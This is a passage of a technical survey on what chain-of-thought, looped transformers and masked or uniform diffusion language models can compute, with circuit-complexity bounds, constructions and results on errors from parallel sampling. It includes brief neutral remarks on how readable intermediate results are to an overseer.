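3. The network turns each of these numbers *z* into the lookup code (*z*, 1, −*z*, −1) from the parity construction, scaled to length one so that equal numbers have a dot product of 1.
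4. A second head compares the code for 1/*k* with those for all the input symbols and copies the symbol with the highest score.
5. The feedforward step looks up the new state in a table with six entries, one for each pair of state and symbol, and the model writes it.

| *k* | Previous state | Symbol found | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *a* | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | *b* | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | *a* | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | *b* | 2 |

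At *k* = 3, for instance, the four input symbols get scores of about 0.894, 0.990, 1 and 0.997, so the head copies the third. After the last state, the model writes the answer in one more pass, such as "no" if the question was whether the ball is back under the first cup. For the permutation word problem, the model would use 120 state tokens and a larger table.

The proof needs its assumptions because the scores are so close together. The correct symbol's score exceeds its neighbour's by roughly 1/(2*k*⁴), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ at *k* = 1,000. The network can detect such a small difference only if its precision grows with log *n*, and can use it only if attention picks the highest score however small the margin. Merrill and Sabharwal also need a slightly modified normalisation step that lets a layer rescale a chosen part of its vector. Li and colleagues avoid the small differences by storing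 positions in binary across about log *n* entries of the vector, so constant precision is enough. Their model simulates a Boolean circuit and writes the output of one gate per token. The code for each position contains the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs.

A Turing machine is harder to simulate because its tape can hold far more than fits into a token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the model write only what changes at each step: the new state, the symbol written, and the direction the head moves. To read the symbol under the head, the model adds up all the recorded moves to get the head's position, then finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there and looks up the symbol written at that step. If there is no such step, the cell still has its original contents. Each step of the machine takes one token, so an algorithm that runs for *n*²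 steps needs about *n*² tokens.

The tokens in this construction form a complete log of the computation. The theorem does not imply that a trained model would keep its log in a form people can understand.

### How long the chain has to be

The constructions give a number of steps that is enough, but a cleverer one might manage with fewer. Limits on running time provide only weak lower bounds. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, point out that if a problem takes time *t*(*n*) and a pass takes time *n*², the chain must have at least about *t*(*n*)/*n*² tokens. For concrete problems in P, hardly anyone has proved that more than linear time is necessary, and dividing that by *n*² leaves nothing. (For NP-hard problems the argument does work, since they have no chains of polynomial length unless P = NP.)

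Better bounds require a simplified model of attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes unique hard attention, in which each head copies from a single position. Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit how much information can flow through the text. For each new token, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually selected tokens can pass from the text before any given point to the text after it. The table gives the minimum chain length in each model, up to a constant factor.

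| Problem | Amiri and colleagues | Tomlinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| parity of *n* bits | *n* | no chain needed |
| whether *n* bits contain more ones than zeros | not studied | *n* |
| middle digit of the product of two *n*-digit numbers | *n* | not studied |
| median of *n* numbers | *n* | not studied |
| whether two numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero with the last one | not studied | *n* |
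| route between two points in a network with *m* links and *v* points | *m* log *v* | *m* |

Every chain in the table grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Amiri and colleagues write each link as a string of about log *v* bits, which adds the extra factor in the last row. Their bounds are close to the best possible. For multiplication, a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about *n* log *n* tokens, far fewer than the *n*² of the method taught in school.

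To prove the bound for parity, Amiri and colleagues suppose that the chain is much shorter than the input. They fix some of the input bits so that each attention head's highest score always falls among the fixed bits. Every vector, and so every written token, then depends on only a few of the remaining free bits. They fix the bits that the written tokens depend on, which are few in total because the chain is short. This determines the chain and the answer, although most of the input can still vary. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some input. The same method shows that a regular language either lies in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain of linear length.

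In their proofs, Tomlinson and colleagues construct two inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. Some problems need only a shorter chain. For example, the number of tokens needed to follow a series of pointers depends on the number of pointers to follow, not on the length of the input.

Neither set of bounds holds for transformers in general. Parity needs a long chain in one model and none in the other, and a transformer with logarithmic precision and averaging attention can solve both parity and majority in a single pass. The information-flow model is also unrealistically powerful, as Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge, because after copying out its input once it can solve any problem, including ones that no computer can solve. This extra power does not weaken the lower bounds, but it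 means that a chain length that is enough in the model may be too short for a real transformer.

One reason to take the linear bounds seriously comes from training. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when every input bit affects the answer, the weights that solve the task occupy a very narrow region, which training rarely finds for long inputs. A chain of thought makes the task much easier to learn by breaking it into steps that each depend on a few tokens. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve these problems with a shorter chain.

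Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Its reasoning token count grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input on majority, the three-number problem and the route problem, and its accuracy fell substantially when its token budget was too small. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how short a chain could have worked, and both models used considerably more tokens than the bounds require.

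### Chain of thought compared with looping

A looped transformer also gains depth by running the same layers again, but it passes whole vectors to the next run, whereas a chain of thought passes a token. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two by representing a computation as a graph of small operations that feed into one another. A chain of thought works through the graph one operation at a time, so its length is proportional to the size of the graph. A looped model can carry out all the operations on the same level together, so the number of loops is proportional to the graph's depth. For example, combining 1,024 rearrangements of the cups in pairs takes 1,023 merges on ten levels, so a chain of thought needs about a thousand tokens and a looped model needs about ten loops.

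This separates the two models when they get the same number of rounds. At logarithmic precision and with enough width or padding, a looped model can compute everything in TCᵏ with (log *n*)ᵏ loops, whereas a model that writes (log *n*)ᵏ tokens stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. Xu and Sato prove the limit on written tokens by dividing the chain into blocks of log *n* tokens. A constant-depth circuit can try all possible contents of a block at once, so the depth depends only on the number of blocks, which is (log *n*)ᵏ⁻¹. The looped model is therefore strictly more powerful if TCᵏ⁻¹ ≠ TCᵏ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

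Finding a route through a network is a good example for log *n* rounds. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with *d* layers and suitable weights can solve this problem for networks with up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. No fixed transformer could solve it for all sizes with a chain of log *n* tokens, unless the problem is in TC0. Xu and Sato's examples for (log *n*)² rounds are less convincing. They say that looping can solve linear equations, matching in bipartite graphs, and membership in a fixed context-free language, and that a chain of the same length cannot. But threshold circuits of depth log *n* can solve all three, so the bound on chains does not show that a chain of that length would fail.

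The advantage in rounds disappears if both models can take polynomially many, since either can then evaluate any polynomial-size circuit. Counting rounds also favours looping, because each loop updates every position in the text, while writing a token adds only one. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) defends this measure on the grounds that a round of either kind takes a similar amount of time. Writing a token requires little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so most of the hardware sits idle, while a loop uses that hardware. This justifies using rounds to compare speed, but not total computation. Whichever measure is used, the two methods differ greatly for an overseer, because the thousand tokens in the cup example record every partial result and the ten loops record none.

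Xu and Sato also prove one result in favour of chain of thought. A model that samples its tokens can estimate the number of solutions to certain problems, while a looped model without randomness cannot do so in polynomially many loops. This assumes that some efficient randomised methods of approximate counting have no efficient deterministic equivalent. Many theorists expect the opposite, because they believe efficient algorithms never need randomness. The advantage comes from the random choices, not the written text, so a looped model with random bits in its input could use the same methods.

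### Small transformers with and without a chain

Several of these papers also test whether training finds suitable weights. Li and colleagues trained transformers with one to twelve layers to combine permutations of five objects. Without a chain of thought, models with two or more layers were 100% accurate on three permutations, but every model scored about 20% on six or more, the same as guessing each number. With a chain, even shallow models solved the task. On repeated squaring modulo a prime, a twelve-layer model without a chain fell from 52% accuracy on the shortest inputs to 11% on the longest. With a chain, a single layer was enough.

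A chain also gives the model more to learn from, since every intermediate result is an extra training label. Li and colleagues therefore trained some models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, models without a chain did no better than chance, but adding these labels let shallow models succeed at moderate lengths. On permutations, only models that could read the results back did well, which is evidence that the feedback itself matters. Limited depth can't fully explain why the others did poorly, however, because composing six permutations takes only three rounds of merging, and twelve layers should be enough for that.

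Feng and colleagues trained models on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard dynamic programming tasks, with a million examples for each dataset. Three-layer models that used chain of thought were almost perfect on all four tasks, including equations with five variables, where the chain runs to about 500 tokens. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. Accuracy on arithmetic fell only from 100% to 95.8% when the researchers left out 30% of the intermediate steps in the training data and corrupted 30% of the rest.

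In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, models without a chain performed at chance on the route problem except on very small networks, while models with a full chain were perfectly accurate at every size tested, up to 35 points. For parity, the researchers also varied the chain's length, on inputs of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but not when the gaps were much longer. Replacing the parities with dots helped far less, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

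## Proofs about what diffusion decoding can compute

A masked diffusion model can use the fast parallel methods of a looped transformer while writing its intermediate results as text. Its possible speedup over a chain of thought depends on how many tokens it may write per round, because each round's results must fit into the draft that the next round reads. Svete and Sabharwal proved most of the basic theorems by translating diffusion into padded looped transformers, whose computational power theorists already knew.

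### A planner and a predictor

In their model, the sequence starts as an input of *n* tokens followed by *P* blanks for the output. At each denoising step, the predictor produces a token for every output position, and the planner selects which positions receive their predicted token. The other positions stay unchanged. After *T* steps, the last position holds the answer. The planner and predictor are both transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision.

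The textbook version of masked diffusion has no planner and chooses at random which blanks to fill. It may therefore have to fill in the final answer before any of the intermediate results, and if its predictor were also perfect, it could solve only problems in AC0.

Most released models have no separate planner either, and usually fill the blanks where the network is most confident. Svete and Sabharwal show that this way of choosing positions can replace a planner. A single transformer runs the planner and the token-predicting network side by side, and subtracts a large number from all the token scores at the positions the planner rejects. If the planner chose *k* positions, those are then the *k* positions with the highest scores. The sampler has to rank positions by their raw scores, because subtracting the same amount from every score at a position doesn't change the probabilities there.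 It also has to be given *k*, which can differ from step to step.

### Denoising steps as loops

Let MDM[*T*, *P*] stand for the problems that such a model can solve in *T* steps with *P* output positions, and PLT[*T*, *P*] for those that a looped transformer can solve with *T* loops and *P* padding tokens. If the looped transformer's vectors have *D* entries, then

$$\mathrm{MDM}[T, P] \subseteq \mathrm{PLT}[T, P] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{PLT}[T, P] \subseteq \mathrm{MDM}[T, (n+P)D]$$

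The first inclusion is the easier one. One loop runs the planner, then the predictor, and then picks the highest-scoring token at each chosen position, all inside the network. (A diffusion model draws its tokens at random, so the looped transformer also gets random noise as an input to each loop.)

For the second inclusion, the diffusion model uses tokens to store the vectors that a looped transformer carries from one loop to the next, because only tokens are kept between denoising steps. Each of the *n* + *P* positions gets *D* output tokens, one for each entry of its vector. The network's last layers copy the entries into these tokens, and at the next step its first layers rebuild the vectors from them. With 2,000 positions and vectors of 50 entries, the draft would have 100,000 tokens, all overwritten at every step. Since *D* grows only with log *n*, the two kinds of model have the same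 power up to a logarithmic factor in space.

The tokens in this construction are the raw contents of the network's internal state, so a person would find them about as hard to read as a memory dump. The equivalence therefore guarantees that the computation passes through the draft, but not that people could understand it. Svete and Sabharwal expect trained masked models to be easier to follow than looped ones, because masked models are trained to complete partly hidden human text, while looped transformers get feedback only on their final answer and have to develop their own intermediate steps. This prediction about training is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

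### What each number of steps can solve

The equivalence turns the earlier results about loops into results about denoising steps.

| Denoising steps | Output positions | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| constant | polynomial in *n* | exactly AC0 |
| about log *n* | about *n* | all regular languages, and some others |
| about (log *n*)ᵈ | polynomial in *n* | exactly ACᵈ |
| any fixed power of log *n* | polynomial in *n* | exactly NC |
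| polynomial in *n* | polynomial in *n* | only problems in P |

According to the first row, a model that takes a fixed number of steps can compute no more than a single padded pass can. Such a model cannot compute parity for every input length, whether it takes 50 steps or 5,000. The last row gives only an upper limit, but diffusion can imitate a chain of thought token by token, so polynomially many steps should be enough for every problem in P.

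A chain of thought gets much less out of the same number of rounds. With log *n* tokens and fixed precision it stays within AC0, while diffusion with log *n* steps can already solve the permutation word problem. Svete and Sabharwal prove a gap only for log *n* rounds and leave longer chains open, but Xu and Sato's limit of TCᵏ⁻¹ for chains of (log *n*)ᵏ tokens fills this in. Let NCᵏ be the class of problems with two-input circuits of depth (log *n*)ᵏ. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) gives the standard order of these classes:

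$$\mathrm{NC}^k \subseteq \mathrm{AC}^k \subseteq \mathrm{TC}^k \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^{k+1}$$

TCᵏ⁻¹ therefore lies inside ACᵏ, the class of problems diffusion can solve in (log *n*)ᵏ steps. So at every level of the table, diffusion can solve everything a chain with the same number of rounds can, and more unless the two classes are equal.

### A list of 1,024 permutations

The permutation word problem shows where the saving comes from. To combine the earlier list of 1,024 rearrangements of five cups, a chain of thought needs 1,023 tokens and 1,023 passes, because it computes each product from the previous one.

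A masked diffusion model gets 1,023 blanks. At the first step the planner selects blanks 1 to 512, and blank *i* receives the product of items 2*i* − 1 and 2*i* on the list. At the second step, blank 513 receives the product of output tokens 1 and 2, blank 514 that of tokens 3 and 4, and so on up to blank 768. From then on, blank *j* always combines output tokens 2*j* − 1,025 and 2*j* − 1,024. The tenth step fills blank 1,023 with the product of the entire list. The number of products at each step halves:

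$$512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 1{,}023$$

Diffusion thus computes the same number of products as the chain of thought, but in 10 rounds instead of 1,023. It can group the factors in any way because combining *a* with *b* and then the result with *c* gives the same answer as combining *a* with the product of *b* and *c*.

Both methods also leave 1,023 tokens behind, whereas a looped transformer would leave none. The chain of thought records the order of the cups after every rearrangement, and the diffusion model records the combined effect of increasingly long stretches of the list. An overseer could check each token against the two it came from. In this example, the diffusion model is faster, and all its intermediate results remain visible.

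The construction depends on information in the position codes. For output position 700, for instance, the network needs the positions of the operands, which are 375 and 376. Svete and Sabharwal's fixed-precision transformers cannot compute divisions, remainders or the binary form of a number, so the position codes supply the results. The codes depend only on the position and the length of the input, so they cannot reveal the answer. But the proof would not work without them, because the network could not find its intermediate results again and extra steps would be of little use. The rows of the table for (log *n*)ᵈ steps need even more information in the codes, because they rely on the earlier construction for looped transformers, in which the codes contain the wiring of an entire circuit. A trained model with ordinary position codes would have to learn some other way to find its operands.

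### Problems that resist merging

Merging works here because only 120 states can pass from one item to the next, so a single token can describe the effect of any stretch of the list, whatever its length. Merging does not work for circuits in general. In a circuit with 1,024 layers of 1,000 gates each, where every layer reads the one before it, the state passed between layers has 1,000 bits and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. To merge two layers ahead of time, a model would have to describe what they do to each of those values. With only one gate per layer, a single bit would pass between layers and merging would work again. The circuit value problem is P-complete, so if NC ≠ P, no method can evaluate every circuit in a polylogarithmic number of rounds.

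Parallel denoising can speed up some P-complete problems, so Svete and Sabharwal go too far in concluding that these problems do not benefit from it at all. NC ≠ P would rule out solving the general problem in a polylogarithmic number of steps, but it allows smaller savings. In the circuit above, a diffusion model can fill in all 1,000 gates of a layer at once and finish in 1,024 rounds, while a chain of thought that writes one gate per token takes about a million steps. Grammar membership, another of their examples, is P-complete only when the grammar is part of the input. For a fixed grammar, about log *n* denoising steps are enough.

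If a problem must be solved one small step at a time, autoregressive models have the advantage because they can store and reuse the vectors for earlier tokens. A model with two-way attention has to recompute those vectors whenever the draft changes.

### Translating one kind of decoding into the other

Each kind of model can imitate the other on any problem, but the general translations are expensive. If CoT[*T*] again stands for what a transformer can solve with *T* written tokens, and the diffusion model has *L* layers, Svete and Sabharwal's results give

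$$\mathrm{CoT}[T] \subseteq \mathrm{MDM}[T,\; T + (n+T)^2]$$

$$\mathrm{MDM}[T, P] \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}[L\,T\,(n+P)]$$

The diffusion model imitates a chain of thought by filling in one token per step. The quadratic term comes from two-way attention. In an autoregressive model, the vector at position *b* depends only on the first *b* tokens, but two-way attention would make it depend on later tokens too. The diffusion model therefore sets aside a separate block of positions for each *b* and copies only the first *b* tokens into it. For a chain of 1,023 tokens on an input of 1,024, this takes about 4.2 million positions. The separate blocks would be unnecessary if the diffusion model used one-way attention, and Svete and Sabharwal think a better construction might need fewer positions even with two-way attention.

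In the other direction, a chain of thought simulating a diffusion model cannot overwrite anything, so it writes the whole draft out again after every step. This accounts for the factor *T*. The factor *L* comes from imitating two-way attention with one-way attention, as in the section on padding. A ten-layer diffusion model that takes ten steps over 2,047 positions would become a chain of 204,700 tokens. A chain of 1,023 tokens solves the permutation problem directly, but the translation is much longer because it has to work for every problem.

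The proof uses an intermediate model, an autoregressive transformer that writes many tokens in each pass. This model can imitate diffusion in the same number of passes, *T*. The number of passes grows only in the last step, which translates this model into one that writes a single token per pass. Diffusion's theoretical speed advantage therefore comes from writing many tokens at once, and any other method of doing so would share it.

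### One circuit layer per round

Svete and Sabharwal's theorems concern yes-or-no questions, but language models also have to produce varied text. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) studies how quickly diffusion can sample strings from a given distribution. The paper represents the distribution as a circuit that receives random bits along with its input. If the circuit has depth *d* and *N* nodes (inputs, random bits and gates), a masked diffusion model with *N* positions can sample from the same distribution in *d* rounds. The known constructions for chain of thought use one token per gate, so their number of rounds grows with *N*.

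The model reserves one position for every node and sorts the positions by layer. In each round, it reads the most recently filled layer and fills in the next. The pattern of blanks shows which layer comes next, so the model needs no clock. Random bits get their own positions because a diffusion model draws all the tokens of a round independently. If two gates depend on the same random bit, that bit has to be in the draft before the model fills in either gate.

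The word "optimal" in the title refers to the number of rounds. Jiang and colleagues assume that each round is a circuit of constant depth *c*, so *D* rounds form a circuit of depth *cD*. If no circuit of depth less than *d* can generate the distribution, the model needs at least *d*/*c* rounds, and the construction uses a number of rounds within a constant factor of this lower bound. The theorem shows that a suitable predictor exists for each target circuit. It does not describe a single network that could generate the distributions of all target circuits, or a way to train one.

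Using fewer rounds also doesn't necessarily reduce the total arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model with stored vectors computes one new position per round, while a diffusion model computes all *L* positions in its text, so each diffusion round takes about *L* times as much arithmetic. The two kinds of round take equally long only if the hardware can process all the positions in parallel. In the permutation example, the diffusion model would process all 2,047 positions in each of ten rounds, while the autoregressive model would process each position about once, so diffusion would use about ten times the arithmetic in a hundredth of the rounds.

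### What a model gains by overwriting its text

A plain masked model can never erase an intermediate result, even if it needs the result only once. Its text therefore has to be as long as the circuit is large. Remasking and revision reduce this to roughly the width *w* of the circuit, the number of nodes in its largest layer. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of 1,000 nodes, Jiang and colleagues' theorems give these numbers:

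| Model | Positions, in general | Positions, in the example | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain masked diffusion | *N* | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| with remasking | 2*w* + 2⌈log₂(*d* + 1)⌉ | 2,020 | 1,001 |
| with revision | *w* + ⌈log₂(*d* + 1)⌉ | 1,010 | 1,001 |

With remasking, the model divides its text into two halves. It reads one layer from the first half, writes the next layer into the second, turns the first half back into blanks, and then repeats the process in the opposite direction. With revision, it can write each layer over the previous one. In both cases, the pattern of blanks no longer shows which layer the computation has reached, so the model also writes the current layer's number in binary.

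Jiang and colleagues treat the circuits that read this number as having constant depth. This is correct if the gates can have many inputs, so their result holds for models as powerful as AC0. With two-input gates, the depth grows with log *d*, which would be a problem for circuits that get deeper as the input grows.

Revision saves space by overwriting earlier results, which makes the computation harder to oversee. In plain masked diffusion, the finished text contains every token the model wrote. With revision, the million intermediate results in the example all appear in the draft at some point, but only the last layer is left at the end. An overseer who wants to check the computation has to save the draft after every round.

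Overwriting can also make the difference between possible and impossible. Jiang and colleagues prove this for the task of generating a random string of *n* bits with an even number of ones, where all such strings have to be equally likely and the model has exactly *n* positions. With revision it takes two rounds:

1. Fill the first *n* − 1 positions with independent random bits and the last with 0.
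2. Keep the first bit, and replace every other bit with 1 if it differs from the bit before it in the draft and with 0 if it doesn't.

For example, the draft 100110 becomes 110101. Each 1 in the result marks a place where the draft changes between 0 and 1, counting from an imaginary 0 in front. With that 0 added, the draft begins and ends with 0, so it changes an even number of times, and the result always has an even number of ones. Each new bit depends on only two bits of the draft, so the model can write all the new bits at once.

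Remasking also needs only a constant number of rounds. The model first uses the same method to choose whether each pair of neighbouring positions should contain an even or odd number of ones, and stores this choice in the pair's second position. It then blanks the first position and fills it with a random bit. If the pair now has the wrong number of ones, the model blanks and rewrites the second position.

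Without remasking or revision, no constant number of rounds is enough to sample random strings with an even number of ones if each round is an AC0 circuit. The bits from the first round are final, so they have to be completely random, and the *m* positions that are still blank have to make the total even. Somebody could therefore guess the parity of a random string by putting it in the positions from the first round and letting the model finish. If the remaining *m* bits are all 0, the string must have an even number of ones, and otherwise they guess at random. This beats guessing by 2 to the power −(*m* + 1). Johan Håstad proved in 2014 that AC0 circuits can hardly beat guessing on parity, so *m* must be more than √*n* for long strings. The remaining rounds must then do the same task on more than √*n* positions. Repeating the argument for each round shows that some positions are still blank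 after the last one.

The theorem separates the models only when they have low precision and no extra positions. Given another *n* positions as scratch space, a plain masked model could also produce the string in two rounds, by writing the first-round draft in one half and the final string in the other. With logarithmic precision it would not need the scratch space, because it could write *n* − 1 random bits and then compute the last one by counting.

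### Block size and the number of tokens written

A more recent theorem seems to contradict Svete and Sabharwal. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LED*, prove that masked diffusion with about log *n* steps stays within TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, such a model cannot solve the permutation word problem, which Svete and Sabharwal's model solves in log *n* steps. Zhou and colleagues also prove that uniform diffusion can solve everything in NC1, which makes it look as if uniform models were the more powerful kind. The three theorems are compatible because they give the models different resources:

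| Result | Steps | Space for writing | Precision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masked diffusion, Svete and Sabharwal | about log *n* | about *n* tokens | constant | includes all regular languages |
| masked diffusion, Zhou and colleagues | about log *n* | blocks of constant size | logarithmic | only problems in TC0 |
| uniform diffusion, Zhou and colleagues | polynomial in *n* | one token, rewritten at every step | logarithmic | includes all of NC1 |

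Zhou and colleagues' masked model uses block diffusion with blocks that do not grow with the input. If a block has four positions, ten steps can write at most 40 tokens, whereas pairwise merging has to write 1,023. The proof is the same as the one for short chains of thought, in which a shallow circuit tries every possibility in parallel. With blocks of two binary tokens, there are at most 18 combinations of block state and filling order. Ten steps then allow at most 18¹⁰ histories, or roughly *n*^4.2 for *n* = 1,024, and a circuit of polynomial size can check them all. If the first step could write 512 permutations, that step alone would have 120⁵¹² possible results, too many for such a circuit to check, and the proof would no longer work.

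Released models are somewhere between these two cases, because their blocks have a fixed size but a fairly large one. Suppose a model merges the permutations in pairs, one level per pass, and has to write the results in blocks of *B* tokens. (Both *n* and *B* are powers of two.) As long as a level has at least *B* products, each block takes a single pass. The last few levels share one final block, which takes log₂ *B* passes. The total is

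$$\frac{n}{B} - 1 + \log_2 B$$

The table gives this number for the block sizes of Nemotron Diffusion (16), LLaDA (32) and DiffusionGemma (256).

| Block size | Passes for 1,024 permutations | Passes for 1,048,576 permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (autoregressive) | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 16 | 67 | 65,539 |
| 32 | 36 | 32,772 |
| 256 | 11 | 4,103 |
| entire output | 10 | 20 |

Diffusion with blocks of 256 does almost as well as unrestricted diffusion on the shorter list, but needs about 200 times as many passes on the longer one. For any fixed block size, the number of passes eventually grows in proportion to the input length, as it does for a chain of thought, but with a smaller constant. Svete and Sabharwal's theorem is therefore the better guide when the intermediate results fit into a few blocks, and Zhou and colleagues' theorem is the better guide when they don't.

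The result for uniform diffusion again uses Barrington's translation of a shallow circuit into a list of permutations. Each item on the list specifies one bit of the input and two permutations, one to apply if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The model has a single workspace token, which holds the product so far. At every step, an attention head looks up the bit, and a second layer finds the new product in a table and writes it over the old one. The table has about 3.5 million entries, one for every combination of old product, permutations and bit. The network receives the items one at a time through the timestep embedding, rather than storing the list. This embedding is a vector that normally encodes only how far the diffusion process has got. As with the position codes, the added information does not depend on the input and so cannot contain the answer, but a trained model would have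 to get it from somewhere else.

Revision saves space in this construction, since one token replaces a text of polynomial length. But the construction takes polynomially many steps, so the theorem does not show that uniform diffusion beats masked diffusion, or even chain of thought, with the same number of rounds. A chain of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, and masked block diffusion can do the same by writing such a chain.

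NC1 is also the upper limit for a model with a one-token workspace, even if it takes polynomially many steps. For every step and every possible content of the workspace, a circuit can compute in parallel what the model would write next. This gives one small table per step, and the circuit can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, as it would compose permutations, until a single table describes the whole process. The same limit applies to any workspace of constant size, so solving problems outside NC1 requires a workspace that grows with the input.

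Zhou and colleagues also give a reason developers might still prefer masked models. In masked diffusion, the schedule for filling in tokens does not depend on the network, but a uniform model has to learn when to change a token as well as what to change it to, which adds a second term to its training loss. Near the best possible weights, the extra term lowers the highest stable learning rate and leaves a larger average error. The proof approximates the loss by a quadratic function, so it describes only the end of training. The result agrees with Kuleshov and colleagues' observation that masked models tend to train faster.

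Their method, Lookahead Editing, is meant to combine the two. As in standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model commits it. But the model also keeps a complete proposal for the remaining text, which it can rewrite several times before committing more tokens. With *K* of these lookahead updates, a denoising step takes *K* + 2 forward passes, so counting only the steps would understate how much sequential computation the model can do. A reader who sees only the committed text would also miss the discarded proposals.

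## Proofs about perfect denoisers and errors from parallel sampling

A diffusion model can make mistakes even if its network computes every probability correctly, because it samples the tokens within each step independently. The constructions in the previous section avoided this problem, but ordinary text leaves many choices open, and a model may make several of them in the same step. Other theorems show that when a network's predictions are exactly right, extra denoising steps add nothing to what the model can compute, and some researchers have concluded that diffusion cannot do serial reasoning at all.

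### Independent draws

Suppose two tokens must be AA or BB, with equal probability. Given two blanks, a perfect network assigns A and B a probability of one half at each position. If it fills both blanks in one step, it produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, so the tokens disagree half the time. With ten such pairs filled in one step, the probability that all ten agree is only 1/1,024. More training would not help, since the network's probabilities are already correct.

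Two steps are enough to remove the error if the model fills the first token of every pair and then the second tokens, which by then have only one possible value. The order matters more than the number of steps. If the model instead fills ten randomly chosen blanks out of the twenty and then the other ten, all pairs agree only about 7% of the time.

For a set *S* of positions filled in the same step, the loss is

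$$\text{total correlation} = \sum_{i \in S} H(X_i) - H(X_S)$$

where *H* is the entropy in bits, given the text already written. Each token of a pair has one bit of entropy, and so does the pair as a whole, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Ten pairs have 10 bits, which matches the probability of 2⁻¹⁰. Webb, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion*, split the error of a step into this quantity and the network's own errors at each position, and training can reduce only the latter. (They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's true probability and the probability the model gives it.)

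This limit is separate from circuit depth. When a plain masked model samples random strings with an even number of ones, the independent draws cause no errors. The only obstacle is that an AC0 network cannot compute the parity that determines the last bit. With the AA and BB pairs, the computation is trivial, and all the errors come from the independent draws.

### Errors per token and per text

How much this matters depends on what counts as an error. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, compare a token error rate (TER) with a sequence error rate (SER):

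$$\mathrm{TER}(p) = 2^{\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log_2 p(x)/|x|\right]}, \qquad \mathrm{SER}(p) = 1 - \sum_{x:\, q(x) > 0} p(x)$$

Here *q* is the true distribution of texts and *p* is the model's. The token error rate is the per-token perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The sequence error rate is the probability that the model generates a text that could not occur in the true language.

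A diffusion model can reach nearly optimal perplexity in a number of steps that does not depend on the text's length, at least in *n*-gram languages, where each token depends only on the *n* − 1 before it. About (*n* − 1)/ε*ⁿ* steps bring the logarithm of the perplexity to within 4ε log |*V*| of the best possible value, plus the network's prediction error, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. This number can be very large, for example 30,000 when *n* = 4 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, and the theorem applies only to texts with more tokens than that.

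For the sequence error rate, Feng and colleagues use hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emitting a token at each move. With enough steps and a sufficiently accurate network, diffusion can make the error rate as low as desired. But for some hidden Markov model with 16 tokens, there is a constant *C* such that more than half of the generated texts of length *L* are still invalid after *CL* steps. The number of steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length, which removes the advantage over autoregressive decoding.

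A rough calculation shows how both results can hold. If a model fills positions in random order over *N* steps, two neighbouring tokens fall into the same step with a probability of about 1/*N*. This probability does not depend on the length of the text, so the average error per token does not depend on it either. But the number of neighbouring pairs drawn together in a text of *L* tokens is about *L*/*N*, which grows with length. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a model using 32 steps draws about 31 such pairs, and any one of them can introduce an error. Similarly, a 1% chance of error at each token raises perplexity by only about 1%, but leaves 37% of 100-token texts and 0.004% of 1,000-token texts free of errors.

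Feng and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on 2-, 3- and 4-gram languages and on hidden Markov models, using about a million texts of up to 512 tokens for each. With about 64 steps, the diffusion models had a perplexity close to that of an autoregressive model of the same size and ran 1.57 times as fast. The share of invalid texts fell much more slowly with more steps and was still above zero at 2,048, while the autoregressive models produced none. At 2,048 steps, an average of only one pair of neighbouring tokens per four texts is sampled in the same step, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in the network's predictions.

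On ordinary English text, a small diffusion model matched GPT-2 medium's perplexity with 32 steps for 1,024 tokens and was 2.28 times as fast. On grade-school mathematics, another diffusion model's accuracy dropped sharply once it had fewer steps than tokens. The perplexity experiments score generated texts under a reference model, whereas the theorem scores real texts under the diffusion model. Repetitive text can easily get a good perplexity score under a reference model.

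### How many steps a distribution needs

Later theorems replace the two extremes with a number of steps that depends on how strongly the tokens are related. Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that after *T* steps of roughly equal size, in random order, the error is at most

$$\frac{C}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{L} I\left(X_i; X_{-i}\right) + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

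where *I*(*Xᵢ*; *X*₋ᵢ) is the information that the rest of the text carries about token *i*, and ε_train is the network's prediction error. Doubling the number of steps thus roughly halves the sampling error. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no better formula of this kind holds for all distributions.

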